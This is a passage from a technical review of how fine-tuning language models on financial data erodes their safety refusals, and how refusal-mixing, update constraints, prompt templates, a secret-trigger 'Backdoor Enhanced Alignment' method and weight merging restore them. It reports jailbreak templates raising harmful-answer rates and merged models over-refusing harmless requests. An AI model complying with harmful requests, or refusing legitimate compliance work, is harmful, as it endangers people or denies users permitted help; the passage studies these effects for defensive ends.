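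Uncertainty about which models Fraser and colleagues used weakens their evidence. Their paper describes the two open models as instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained versions. If they used the pretrained versions, the models rarely refused even before fine-tuning, and some of the increase in harmful answers came from learning to follow instructions.

Training on new answers also moves the weights more than training on self-written answers, which are already likely under the model. This may explain the result, since Chen and colleagues' bound limits the loss of safety by how far the weights move. The damage from high learning rates in Qi, Zeng and colleagues' experiments is also consistent with this explanation, though neither team measured how far the weights had moved.

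### Mixing in refusals

The simplest protection is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the finance training data. This counters the overwriting that Hsiung and colleagues describe.

Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data can reduce harmful answers, but the size of the reduction varies. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples reduced the rate to 21.8%. With 500 examples it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the original rate. Hsiung and colleagues had better results on a narrower task. When they fine-tuned their fully aligned 7-billion-parameter model on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, the rate reached 29.7%. Adding safety examples equal to 3% of the data reduced it to 2.7% without making the summaries worse. On Alpaca,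 the same proportion only reduced the rate from 32.3% to 21.7%.

Chen and colleagues offer a theory that may help explain the difference. In their account, the developer minimises

financial loss + λ × loss on the safety data,

where λ sets how much weight the safety data gets. Raising λ protects refusals better, but only as far as the new safety data resembles the data that originally aligned the model. The cost in financial skill has an upper limit:

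loss of skill ≤ λ × Σ *s*(*x*) × *d*(*x*),

where the sum covers the prompts that appear in both datasets, *s*(*x*) is the share of the safety data made up of prompt *x*, and *d*(*x*) measures how much the two datasets' answers to it differ. If no prompt appears in both, the limit is zero. Summarising chats has little in common with refusing crimes, whereas Alpaca's open-ended requests look much more like the harmful ones.

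The overlap is easiest to see in compliance material. Suppose the financial data includes an answer to "How do criminals split cash deposits?" for trainee compliance officers, while the safety data includes a refusal to the same question. The model can't satisfy both, and a higher λ makes the conflict worse. The developer should instead give the two examples different prompts that make the purpose clear, so that the model learns to explain warning signs to the trainee and refuse someone who wants to avoid detection.

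*AsFT* (2025) compared mixing safety data into the training data with a method that constrains the weights, and found that the safety data was effective only within a narrow range of learning rates. Outside that range, harmful answers rose rapidly.

### Constraining the update

A developer can also limit how far fine-tuning moves the model. Qi, Panda and colleagues applied the limit to the opening tokens, since refusals depend on them. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every token in the training answer. Their method multiplies the push on each token by

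weight = 2 ÷ (1 + *r*ᵝ),

where *r* is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original aligned model, and β sets the strictness of the limit. At the start of training, *r* is 1 and so is the weight. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as it was, the weight is about 0.48 for the first token, 0.02 for the next four and 0.89 for later ones. The opening soon stops changing much, while the rest of the answer trains almost normally.

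The following table shows the results on harmless data. Task scores measure overlap with a reference answer for summaries and database queries, and accuracy for maths. All figures are percentages:

| Model and task | Harmful answers: before | Ordinary training | Constrained training | Task score: ordinary | Task score: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
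| Llama-2-7B-Chat, database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, school maths | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, summaries | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, database queries | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, school maths | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

For Llama, the constraint prevented most of the loss of refusals on summaries and queries and barely reduced task performance. On maths, it lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, though few refusals would have been lost without it. Gemma lost few refusals even without the constraint, so the benefit depends on the starting model.

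The method needs no safety data, but it has not been tested on financial tasks and could work poorly in two common cases. When the model labels a headline with a single word, that word is the opening token, so the constraint slows learning of the task itself. In a reasoning model, protecting the first five tokens of its reasoning may do little to protect a refusal that comes several hundred tokens later.

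Qi, Panda and colleagues also tried training a model, before any further fine-tuning, to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 safety examples. In half of these, on average, the answer began to comply and then changed to a refusal. When a test supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful results fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Later fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the new model's safety less than the original's. The new model's answers to ordinary requests were slightly worse, beating a reference model's 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original.

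*AsFT* constrains the weights instead of the output. It penalises changes in directions that lead away from the region where the model stays safe, and restricts other changes less. This is more selective than keeping all the weights close to their old values, which limited learning of the new skill too much in Chen and colleagues' experiments. *AsFT* worked with penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10, and across a wider range of learning rates than mixing in safety data did.

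### Controlling the prompt template

The prompt template is the text around a user's question, including the system prompt and the markers between turns. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the template greatly affects how many refusals survive. They recommend leaving the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and adding them when people use the model. In experiments with Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, this significantly reduced unsafe behaviour after training on maths, medical conversations and general instructions.

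A likely reason is that the model learns to associate the training template with answering. If every financial example begins with "Refuse requests for help with fraud" and then answers a harmless question, the model is trained on thousands of cases where that instruction makes no difference.

Another method, Backdoor Enhanced Alignment, puts a secret string of text before only the refusals in the training data. The developer then adds the same string to the system prompt when the model is in use. In Hsiung and colleagues' tests on their fully aligned model, this reduced harmful answers after Alpaca training from 32.3% to 3.7%, but general answer quality fell from 5.96 to 5.26 out of 10. The method is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' advice because neither pairs the protective text with ordinary answers during training.

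Both protections depend on the prompt being present. If another team in the bank loads the same weights with its own system prompt, it loses the protections without warning.

### What 216 training runs found

Unlike these experiments, *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026), a single-author preprint, used financial data. It compared three protections across 216 runs. The runs cover every combination of three small instruction-tuned models (TinyLlama 1B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B), three domains (healthcare, law and finance), two versions of the data, four training methods (ordinary training and the three protections), and three random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples.

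For finance, Paramkusham trained LoRA adapters on the attention layers, using 15,000 examples from a financial question-and-answer dataset and Financial PhraseBank. He measured refusals with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test. The requests concerned harm in general rather than financial misconduct. A response counted as a refusal if its first 600 characters contained any of 24 phrases, such as "I cannot", and the attack success rate is the share of responses that did not count as refusals.

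Paramkusham also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite answers based on common false beliefs. The score is higher when the model gives more probability to true answers than to false ones. He calls this factual calibration, but it does not measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

These are the finance results for ordinary training, averaged over the three seeds:

| Model | Attack success: before | After ordinary data | After altered data | TruthfulQA: before | After ordinary data | After altered data |
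|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.015 | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.531 | 0.475 | 0.465 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.085 | 0.112 | 0.153 | 0.434 | 0.456 | 0.452 |
| TinyLlama 1B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.374 | 0.355 | 0.360 |

After training on ordinary data, Gemma answered about 9 of the 200 harmful requests, up from 3, and Llama answered about 22, up from 17. TinyLlama refused none of them even before training, so the test can't show whether training made it less safe. Across all three domains, the share of harmful requests that Gemma and Llama answered rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma after training on healthcare data, while training on legal data changed each model's share by less than 2 points. Paramkusham has not yet tested the differences for statistical significance.

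After ordinary financial training, Gemma's TruthfulQA score fell by 0.056, about a tenth of its original value, while Llama's rose by 0.021. Llama therefore became slightly better at avoiding false beliefs even as it became slightly worse at refusing, so a developer can't infer one change from the other.

About 60% of the examples in the altered data contained misleading statements, and some of the sentiment labels were wrong. Training on this data did not consistently worsen either measure. This result doesn't conflict with the research on emergent misalignment, because misleading context and wrong labels are different from an assistant giving clients harmful advice.

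### Why the three protections failed

None of the protections made Gemma or Llama refuse more often on average, for reasons that a developer can check for.

One protection trained the finished adapter further with DPO, on 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It changed attack success by an average of only −0.001. The training logs explain why. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(*m*),

where *m* measures how far the model has come to favour the better answer over the worse one, relative to a reference model, and σ turns that into a number between 0 and 1. If the model has learned no preference, *m* is 0, σ(*m*) is one half, and the loss is 0.693. It stayed at about 0.693 throughout. The model ranked the pairs correctly 51.5% of the time, little better than tossing a coin. Paramkusham points to the small number of pairs, the low learning rate and the choice of reference model, which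 penalised the financial training itself. The result therefore says nothing about whether well-run preference training would protect a finance model.

The second protection was replay, which mixes safety text into the domain data. It raised attack success for Gemma and Llama by 0.096 on average. For Gemma on ordinary financial data, attack success with replay was 0.020, 0.150 and 0.695 across three seeds, compared with 0.043 for ordinary training. Someone who ran only the first seed would have reported that replay improved refusals.

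The third trained a separate safety adapter and merged it with the financial one. It raised attack success by only 0.013 on average but lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by a further 0.038. An earlier version of the study merged the adapters incorrectly, and attack success rose by 0.091.

Replay and merging most likely didn't help because of the safety data. Paramkusham took it from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations in which people chose the better of two answers. Most of the chosen answers are helpful replies to ordinary requests, and relatively few are refusals. Training on this data alone raised the attack success rate from 0.015 to 0.245 for Gemma and from 0.085 to 0.105 for Llama. TinyLlama's rate fell from 1.000 to 0.880, probably because the model had refused nothing before, so even a few examples of refusals were new to it.

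Paramkusham calls this explanation plausible but unproven. His replay runs for finance also used 61,512 financial examples instead of 15,000, so the extra training could have caused some of the damage. But the healthcare runs used the same 9,502 domain examples with and without replay, and attack success on Gemma rose even more in those runs, by 0.447. More domain data can't explain that rise, although the replay runs also used smaller batches and updated the weights more often.

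In Chen and colleagues' theory, too, safety data protects a model only to the extent that it resembles the data that taught the model to refuse. A collection of mostly helpful answers does not resemble Gemma's refusals, so the failure is weak evidence against mixing in safety examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues used actual refusals, as did Hsiung and colleagues, and both teams reduced harmful answers.

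### A false collapse caused by apostrophes

The first version of Paramkusham's preprint overstated how often Llama 3.2 1B answered harmful requests after training on ordinary legal data. It reported 70.2%, but the figure fell to 10.2% when Paramkusham corrected the scoring program and scored the same responses again. The program had counted refusals as answers because it searched only for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model had started to write "I can’t" with a curly one.

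The error also hid most of the refusals by models trained only on the safety data. Before the correction, Llama and Gemma appeared to answer 98.5% and 99.5% of harmful requests after that training. The corrected figures are 10.5% and 24.5%. A second conclusion at the end of the corrected preprint still contains the old figures, so its abstract and tables are more reliable.

Fine-tuning changes a model's punctuation and phrasing, so a list of refusal phrases that works on the starting model may miss refusals afterwards. Converting all apostrophes and quotation marks to one form fixes the errors caused by those characters. Reading a few dozen of the responses counted as harmful would reveal these errors, along with refusals whose wording isn't on the list.

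### How large the loss is likely to be

Measured losses on harmless data range from almost nothing to more than 25 percentage points:

| Source | Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Zeng and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi, Zeng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | General instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, aligned by the team | Chat summaries | 3.3% | 29.7% |
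| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Gemma-1.1-7B | Chat summaries | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Paramkusham | Gemma-2 2B | Finance | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Paramkusham | Llama 3.2 1B | Finance | 8.5% | 11.2% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the teams used different harmful requests and scored the answers differently. Paramkusham counted any response without a refusal phrase as harmful, even if it was useless. This tends to overstate harm, so a lenient test alone does not explain his smaller losses.

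Several features of Paramkusham's experiment may have kept the effects small. He changed less than half a percent of each model's weights, while Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained all of Llama's. His adapters changed only the attention layers, and Kaplan and colleagues found that attention-only training preserved known facts unusually well. The prompt template may matter most, because he trained with one template and sent the harmful requests in another, the model's original chat format. If fine-tuning ties the habit of answering to the training template, as Lyu and colleagues' results suggest, the models could be less safe when a bank uses them with that template, which he did not test.

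A small drop in refusals of general harmful requests can also hide a large drop in finance. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a lending assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by 4 points, but it refused none of the prompts designed to make it break fair-lending principles, and 96% of its responses to them justified decisions by protected characteristics such as sex or religion. This is one case, and the prompts were adversarial, but discriminatory lending is closer to a bank's real risk than a request for help with violence. *TRIDENT* (2025), which tested 19 models against professional codes of conduct in finance, medicine and law, likewise found that specialised models often failed where strong general ones met basic expectations. However, it compared different models, so it does not show that fine-tuning caused the failures.

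Results also vary with the random seed. Fraser and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same data with five seeds. After four passes, the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. That nine-point spread is larger than the effect Paramkusham measured in finance, though his own seeds varied much less under ordinary training. A developer who compares one protected run with one unprotected run may therefore mistake variation between seeds for an effect of the protection.

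Fine-tuning through a commercial service doesn't always weaken refusals. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, the model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than it had before. They infer that OpenAI had added its own protections. Customers may benefit from these protections but can't see how they work or whether they cover financial misconduct.

### Protecting refusals in a financial training run

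Suppose a bank wants to fine-tune an aligned 8-billion-parameter model on 15,000 questions and answers about its products and procedures. Mixing refusals into the training data is the most practical first step, because it works with any training software. The bank needs about 450 refusal examples to match the 3% that Hsiung and colleagues used. That proportion comes from general data, so the bank should treat it as a first guess and also try higher and lower proportions.

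The model's own refusals are the closest available substitute for its original safety data. Before training, the bank can send harmful requests to the aligned model and keep the proper refusals. The requests should cover general harm as well as fraud, money laundering and unfair lending, because the lending assistant lost its refusals in one area while mostly keeping them in another. If the original model fails to refuse a harmful financial request, someone with compliance experience has to write the refusal. The bank also needs to include legitimate questions that use the same vocabulary, such as how to report a suspicious transfer, or the model may start refusing requests from the bank's compliance staff. Aveni warned that too much safety data can have this effect.

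Before the full run, the bank should train the model on the safety examples alone and count its refusals. If refusals fall, as Gemma's did, the data is unsuitable and adding more will do harm. If the bank uses preference training and the loss stays near 0.693, the model is learning nothing from that training.

Fraser and colleagues' result suggests having the aligned model rewrite each checked financial answer in its own words, so that training changes the model's style less. A reviewer must then confirm that the rewritten answer keeps the original figures and conditions. If the model supplied the facts itself, it would reintroduce the errors that Becker and colleagues found in self-written answers. Self-distillation, which Hayrapetyan and colleagues used to preserve financial skill, follows a similar principle, but its effect on refusals in a finance model is still unmeasured.

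The bank should start with a low learning rate and leave its safety instructions out of the training prompts, then restore them when the model is in use. If refusals still weaken, it can add the constraint on opening tokens, as long as the model answers directly and in full sentences. It should change one protection at a time and repeat each setting with at least three seeds. Three may still be too few to estimate an average, since Gemma's replay results ranged from 0.020 to 0.695, but they were enough to show that the bank should not rely on replay.

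## Adding safety back by combining domain and alignment vectors

Protecting refusals during training helps only if the model already has them. A finance model built directly from a pretrained model has none, and many finance teams lack the data and expertise to align it themselves. If someone else has already aligned the same pretrained model, the finance team can calculate how alignment changed each weight and add those changes to its own model, which takes much less work than aligning it from scratch.

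### Task arithmetic

This kind of calculation is known as task arithmetic, and Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). Subtracting a model's weights before training from its weights afterwards gives a task vector, which records how far training moved each weight. A developer can then add several task vectors to the model they all started from:

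merged weights = starting weights + λ₁ × (first task vector) + λ₂ × (second task vector),

where the coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each vector to add.

Adding two vectors may not produce a model with both skills, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), which studied models that match images with text, calls the necessary condition weight disentanglement: each vector must change the model's output only on its own kind of input. In a finance model, the domain vector should change answers about bond prices but not responses to requests for a weapon, and the alignment vector should do the reverse. Requests for help with tax fraud don't fit this division because they are both financial and harmful. Both vectors may affect the response, so a merged model could handle general harmful requests safely and still fail on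 financial ones.

### How MergeAlign works

*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, which Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2025, names its method MergeAlign. It needs a pretrained model, a finance model trained from it, and an aligned model also trained from it. The calculation is

merged weights = pretrained weights + domain vector + alignment vector.

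Here it is for three invented weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Finance model | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| Aligned model | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.06 |
| Domain vector (finance − pretrained) | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Alignment vector (aligned − pretrained) | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Merged model | 0.58 | −0.26 | 0.09 |

The first weight keeps the whole change from financial training, and the second keeps the whole change from alignment. On the third weight, the two changes have opposite signs and nearly cancel out, so the merged model keeps neither. Real models have billions of weights, and a merge can fail if too many important ones conflict like this.

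Averaging the finance and aligned models instead of adding both vectors would give 0.54, −0.23 and 0.095, because an average keeps only half of each vector.

Thakkar and colleagues merged their models in three to four minutes on one A100 chip, and the merge can also run on an ordinary processor. It requires no safety data or further training, but it does require an aligned model that someone else has already trained.

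### The finance experiment

Thakkar and colleagues used a published finance model with 8 billion parameters, built from the pretrained Llama-3-8B. They took the alignment vector from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's aligned version of Llama-3-8B. They tested safety with 659 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers (the "red-team" prompts below) and 3,021 prompts from the public BeaverTails collection. Other language models judged whether each answer was safe.

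They compared MergeAlign with two kinds of preference training, which they applied to the finance model through LoRA. One was DPO. The other was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which also trains on pairs of better and worse answers but needs no reference model. They also tried Slerp, a merging method that blends the complete weights of two models along an arc instead of adding vectors. The last column is the average over five financial tasks, and all figures are percentages:

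| Model | Safe answers: red-team prompts | Safe answers: BeaverTails | Financial average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama-3-8B | 22.61 | 70.87 | 68.91 |
| Finance model | 52.95 | 79.70 | 74.47 |
| Aligned model | 98.78 | 99.30 | 70.84 |
| Finance model after ORPO | 49.62 | 83.74 | 74.14 |
| Finance model after DPO | 35.05 | 68.48 | 70.42 |
| Slerp | 92.41 | 96.25 | 73.24 |
| MergeAlign | 97.87 | 99.70 | 74.07 |

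Merging cut the number of unsafe answers from about 310 to 14 on the red-team prompts and from about 613 to 9 on BeaverTails. The merged model was about as safe as the aligned one on these tests, and its average score was only 0.4 points lower than the finance model's.

A judge can rate an answer safe even if the model did not refuse. The pretrained model had no refusal training, yet the judge rated 70.87% of its BeaverTails answers safe. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) found a likely reason in a similar model, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. A judge rated 49.1% of that model's answers safe, but only 16.9% contained a refusal phrase, and much of the difference came from incoherent or repetitive text. Some of the finance model's safe answers may also have been incoherent or repetitive, in which case merging improved its refusals by more than the scores indicate.

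The preference-training results are surprisingly poor, and the choice of data may explain why. Thakkar and colleagues trained on 7,000 examples from HH-RLHF, the dataset that made Gemma refuse less often in Paramkusham's study. In a parallel experiment on a medical model, ORPO through LoRA reached 81.46% on BeaverTails. Switching to a dataset with more informative answers to unsafe prompts raised that to 86.13%, and training all the weights on the original data raised it to 89.55%. MergeAlign reached 99.67%. The team did not try the better data and full training together, or repeat either test in finance. The comparison therefore shows only that merging beats a small round of preference training, which is unsurprising because the alignment vector contains the results of Meta's entire alignment process.

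The paper gives conflicting figures for Slerp. Its detailed results give the finance merge 92.41% on the red-team prompts, but a separate comparison of Slerp settings gives 82.83% for what appears to be the same model. MergeAlign's lead over Slerp in finance is therefore either about 5 points or about 15. The medical figure for Slerp is 92.26% in both places. The Slerp finance merge took its middle layers from the finance model and its outer layers from the aligned one, which may be why it was less safe.

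### Choosing the coefficients

Thakkar and colleagues also tried multiplying the two vectors by coefficients before adding them. The plain sum, with both coefficients at 1, worked best, but they did not test values above 1.

Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025) got a slightly different result with the same finance model in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*. They left out the alignment vector and tried nine coefficients for the domain vector, from 0.1 to 0.9. A coefficient of 0.7 averaged 36.50 on 18 financial tasks, against 35.89 for the finance model itself, whose coefficient is in effect 1. The gain is small, and choosing the best of nine settings on the test tasks exaggerates it. But performance was highly sensitive to the coefficient, so a developer should not assume 1 is right for every model.

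### What happened to each financial task

The stable financial average hides large changes in both directions:

| Task | Pretrained | Finance | Aligned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Financial PhraseBank | 63.19 | 65.56 | 71.03 | 74.32 |
| Sentiment, FiQA | 77.55 | 81.70 | 79.14 | 83.19 |
| Classifying news headlines | 81.09 | 87.12 | 84.31 | 87.08 |
| Questions about company reports, ConvFinQA | 50.00 | 74.42 | 61.87 | 67.58 |
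| Recognising names of companies and people | 72.75 | 63.56 | 57.85 | 58.19 |

Merging raised the Financial PhraseBank score by 8.8 points, which made up for most of the losses elsewhere. The aligned model was already better than the finance model at this task, so the alignment vector probably contributed much of the gain.

In ConvFinQA, the model answers a series of questions by finding figures in a company's report and calculating with them. The finance model scored 12.6 points higher than the aligned model on this task, and the merged model kept less than half of that lead. It kept almost none of the finance model's lead on name recognition. The merge would suit a bank that wants to sort headlines by sentiment, but a bank that wants to analyse annual reports would lose much of the benefit of its financial training. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the 0.04-point change on headlines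 can't be distinguished from noise.

### Why reasoning models are a harder case

Thakkar and colleagues also applied MergeAlign to 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models specialised for code and mathematics. The code model became safer and lost little programming skill, but the maths model became worse at mathematics and less safe. The team suggests that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. They then tried DARE, which randomly removes part of each vector and enlarges the rest to compensate. Removing half of each vector improved both skill and safety compared with simply adding the full vectors, but did not solve the problem.

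This failure matters for financial reasoning models such as Fin-R1. ConvFinQA also requires calculation, and it fell the most of the five financial tasks.

Still, merging doesn't always damage reasoning. When Ueda and colleagues merged the finance model with a maths model, the average over their 18 tasks rose from the finance model's 35.89 to 38.92. In one of their examples, though, the question gave a company's 2018 revenue as $1,114 million and asked for the percentage change if 2019 revenue were $2,000 million. The maths model correctly answered 79.5%, but the merged model needlessly rescaled the 2018 figure and answered 0.81%. A refusal test would not detect this kind of error, and the answer could easily look plausible in a report.

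### What the experiment leaves open

The finance model in the main experiment had never been aligned, but it answered 52.95% of the red-team prompts safely, compared with 22.61% for the pretrained model it came from. MergeAlign therefore added safety that the model had never had, and the experiment does not show that MergeAlign can restore refusals weakened by financial training.

Neither safety test focuses on financial misconduct. The closest evidence comes from *The Construction of Instruction-tuned LLMs for Finance without Instruction Data*, in which Hirano and Imajo applied the same sum to a Japanese model with 14 billion parameters. They asked the merged model how to make money through illegal trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. It replied that insider trading and market manipulation are prohibited, warned that the authorities could confiscate the profits, and recommended legal investments.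 That is a good answer, but to a single, bluntly worded request. The aligned model gave no output for the same question, so we can't tell from this example how much of the good behaviour came from the alignment vector.

Thakkar and colleagues did not measure false refusals either. In one example, a domain-trained model explains how to make a walkway slippery, while its merged version warns that doing so is dangerous. The warning is sensible, but a bank also needs to know whether a merged finance model will answer a compliance officer who asks how criminals disguise cash deposits.

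They also did not test calibration, which could get worse when a developer adds the alignment vector. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) treats alignment and calibration as partly competing goals. To balance the two, it blends an aligned model's weights with those of its pretrained version, which is the same as giving the alignment vector a coefficient below 1. The blended versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B scored worse than the aligned versions on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language. A developer who shrinks the alignment vector to make a finance model less overconfident may therefore lose some of the safety the merge was meant to add.

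### Counting the alignment vector twice

The MergeAlign formula assumes that the finance model came directly from the pretrained model. Many finance models did not. DianJin-R1, Llama-Fin and Dragon LLM's models all started from aligned models, so their weights already contain the alignment vector:

finance model = pretrained weights + alignment vector + change from financial training.

Subtracting the pretrained weights then gives a "domain vector" that includes the alignment vector. Adding the alignment vector again produces

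merged weights = pretrained weights + 2 × alignment vector + change from financial training.

Suppose a weight is −0.20 in the pretrained model and −0.26 in the aligned model, and financial training then moves it to −0.25. The supposed domain vector is −0.05 and the alignment vector is −0.06, so the merged weight is −0.20 − 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.31. This is further from the pretrained value than either the aligned weight or the financially trained weight.

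Doubling the alignment vector gives it a coefficient of 2, which Thakkar and colleagues did not test. This might do no harm, since the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that deliberately moves the weights further in the alignment direction to get better results from less training. But doubling the vector could make the model refuse harmless requests or write worse answers, and a developer who does it by accident will not know to look for these problems.

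Measuring the domain vector from the aligned model instead avoids the double counting but repairs nothing:

aligned model + (finance model − aligned model) = finance model.

A finance model built from an aligned model needs a different kind of repair, such as moving its weights partway back towards the aligned model.

If the documentation does not say which model a finance model was trained from, a developer can find out from the weights. The developer subtracts the pretrained model's weights from those of the finance model and from those of the aligned model, then calculates the cosine similarity of the two resulting vectors. This is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Hirano and Imajo found an average of 0.002 across the layers of their Japanese model, whose finance and aligned versions were trained separately from the same pretrained model.

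If the finance model came from the aligned one, the similarity should be much higher. Assuming that the alignment vector and the change from financial training are at right angles, it is

similarity = *a* ÷ √(*a*² + *f*²),

where *a* is the length of the alignment vector and *f* is the length of the change from financial training. If they are equally long, the similarity is 0.71. Even if the financial change is three times as long, it is still 0.32.

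### Merging LoRA adapters incorrectly

To combine a finance adapter with a safety adapter, a developer must add the two LoRA updates, each of which is a product *BA*. Adding the *B* matrices and the *A* matrices separately and then multiplying the sums gives a different result.

The difference is easy to see if each matrix is a single number. Suppose the finance adapter has *B* = 1 and *A* = 2, the safety adapter has *B* = 3 and *A* = 1, and the developer wants to add the safety adapter at half strength. The correct update is

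(1 × 2) + 0.5 × (3 × 1) = 3.5.

Merging the factors separately gives

(1 + 0.5 × 3) × (2 + 0.5 × 1) = 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25.

Multiplying out the brackets shows where the extra comes from:

6.25 = 2 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 3.

The 2 is the finance update, and the 0.75 is the safety update at a quarter of its strength instead of half. The other two numbers are cross terms, which multiply one adapter's *B* by the other's *A*. They make up more than half of the result, although no training produced them.

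The error from merging the factors separately also depends on how the adapter's product is split between *B* and *A*, which is arbitrary. A finance adapter with *B* = 2 and *A* = 1 behaves exactly like the one above, since the product is still 2. But merging its factors with those of the safety adapter gives 3.5 × 1.5 = 5.25 instead of 6.25, while the correct method still gives 3.5.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the cross terms do in practice. *Mostly Reading* (2026) merged adapters that had each learned a document, scaling the factors so that each adapter's own update had the right strength. This worked about as well as merging the products, and sometimes slightly better, which suggests that some of the damage in earlier comparisons came from the wrong strength rather than the cross terms. But the same paper reports that cross terms lowered scores on eight image tasks by about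 ten points even when the strengths matched. Neither comparison measured refusals, though Paramkusham's incorrect merge weakened them more than his corrected one did.

A developer can avoid the problem completely by multiplying each adapter's matrices together before combining the results, as *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) does. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), which merges adapters for an image model, gets the same result by placing the matrices side by side. With this method, the merged *B* in the example above is the row (1, 1.5) and the merged *A* is the column (2, 1), so their product is 1 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.5. The ranks add, so two adapters of rank 8 become one of rank 16. Many adapters also store a separate scaling number, which the developer must apply to each update before merging.

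LoRA also makes MergeAlign simple to apply. If a developer trained a finance adapter on the pretrained model, the adapter's update is the domain vector. Attaching the adapter to the aligned model therefore gives the same weights as the MergeAlign formula, with no factors to combine.

### Later replications and criticism

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the finance safety experiment. Ueda and colleagues used the same finance model but ran no safety tests. *AlignMerge* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports better alignment than "MergeAlign" across five model families, but it uses that name for another team's method, which relies on synthetic safety data. Its results therefore neither confirm nor contradict those of Thakkar and colleagues.

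The most serious criticism, made by Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *When Skills Meet Safety*, is that researchers have judged MergeAlign and most similar methods on fixed lists of harmful prompts, while a real attacker keeps trying new wording. The team merged a maths skill into aligned Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but did not rerun MergeAlign itself. On fixed prompts, the merged Qwen models gave harmful answers 10 to 24% of the time, and the merged Llama models no more than 8%. When the team tried six publicly known jailbreak templates on each request, the rates rose to 66 to 76% for Qwen and 22 to 24% for Llama.

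Much of the merged model's weakness came from the aligned Qwen model, which was already easy to attack before the merge. MergeAlign's finance model was based on Llama and may resist attacks better than these Qwen results suggest. But Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 are both based on Qwen, and a developer building a similar model can't assume that an alignment vector will make it resistant to attack.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found that merging can preserve refusals while destroying a more subtle safety skill. They trained one copy of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to refuse harmful requests and another to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm, then used four methods to merge the two models with equal weight. The merged models still refused 81 to 85% of adversarial requests, but their grading accuracy fell from 77% to between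 0.6 and 12.9%, which is worse than guessing. They also refused 19 to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original Gemma model.

The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. Low similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that both skills will survive a merge, although Hirano and Imajo give it as the reason theirs worked. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference in size, since the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) also argues that larger updates tend to dominate a merge, and finds that LoRA adapters differ in size more than fully fine-tuned models do. But size may not explain everything. When Choudhary's team made the refusal vector smaller by retraining the refusal model on much less data, grading still failed under three of the four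 merging methods. Under the fourth, accuracy recovered to only 20%, and the model refused only 29% of adversarial requests.

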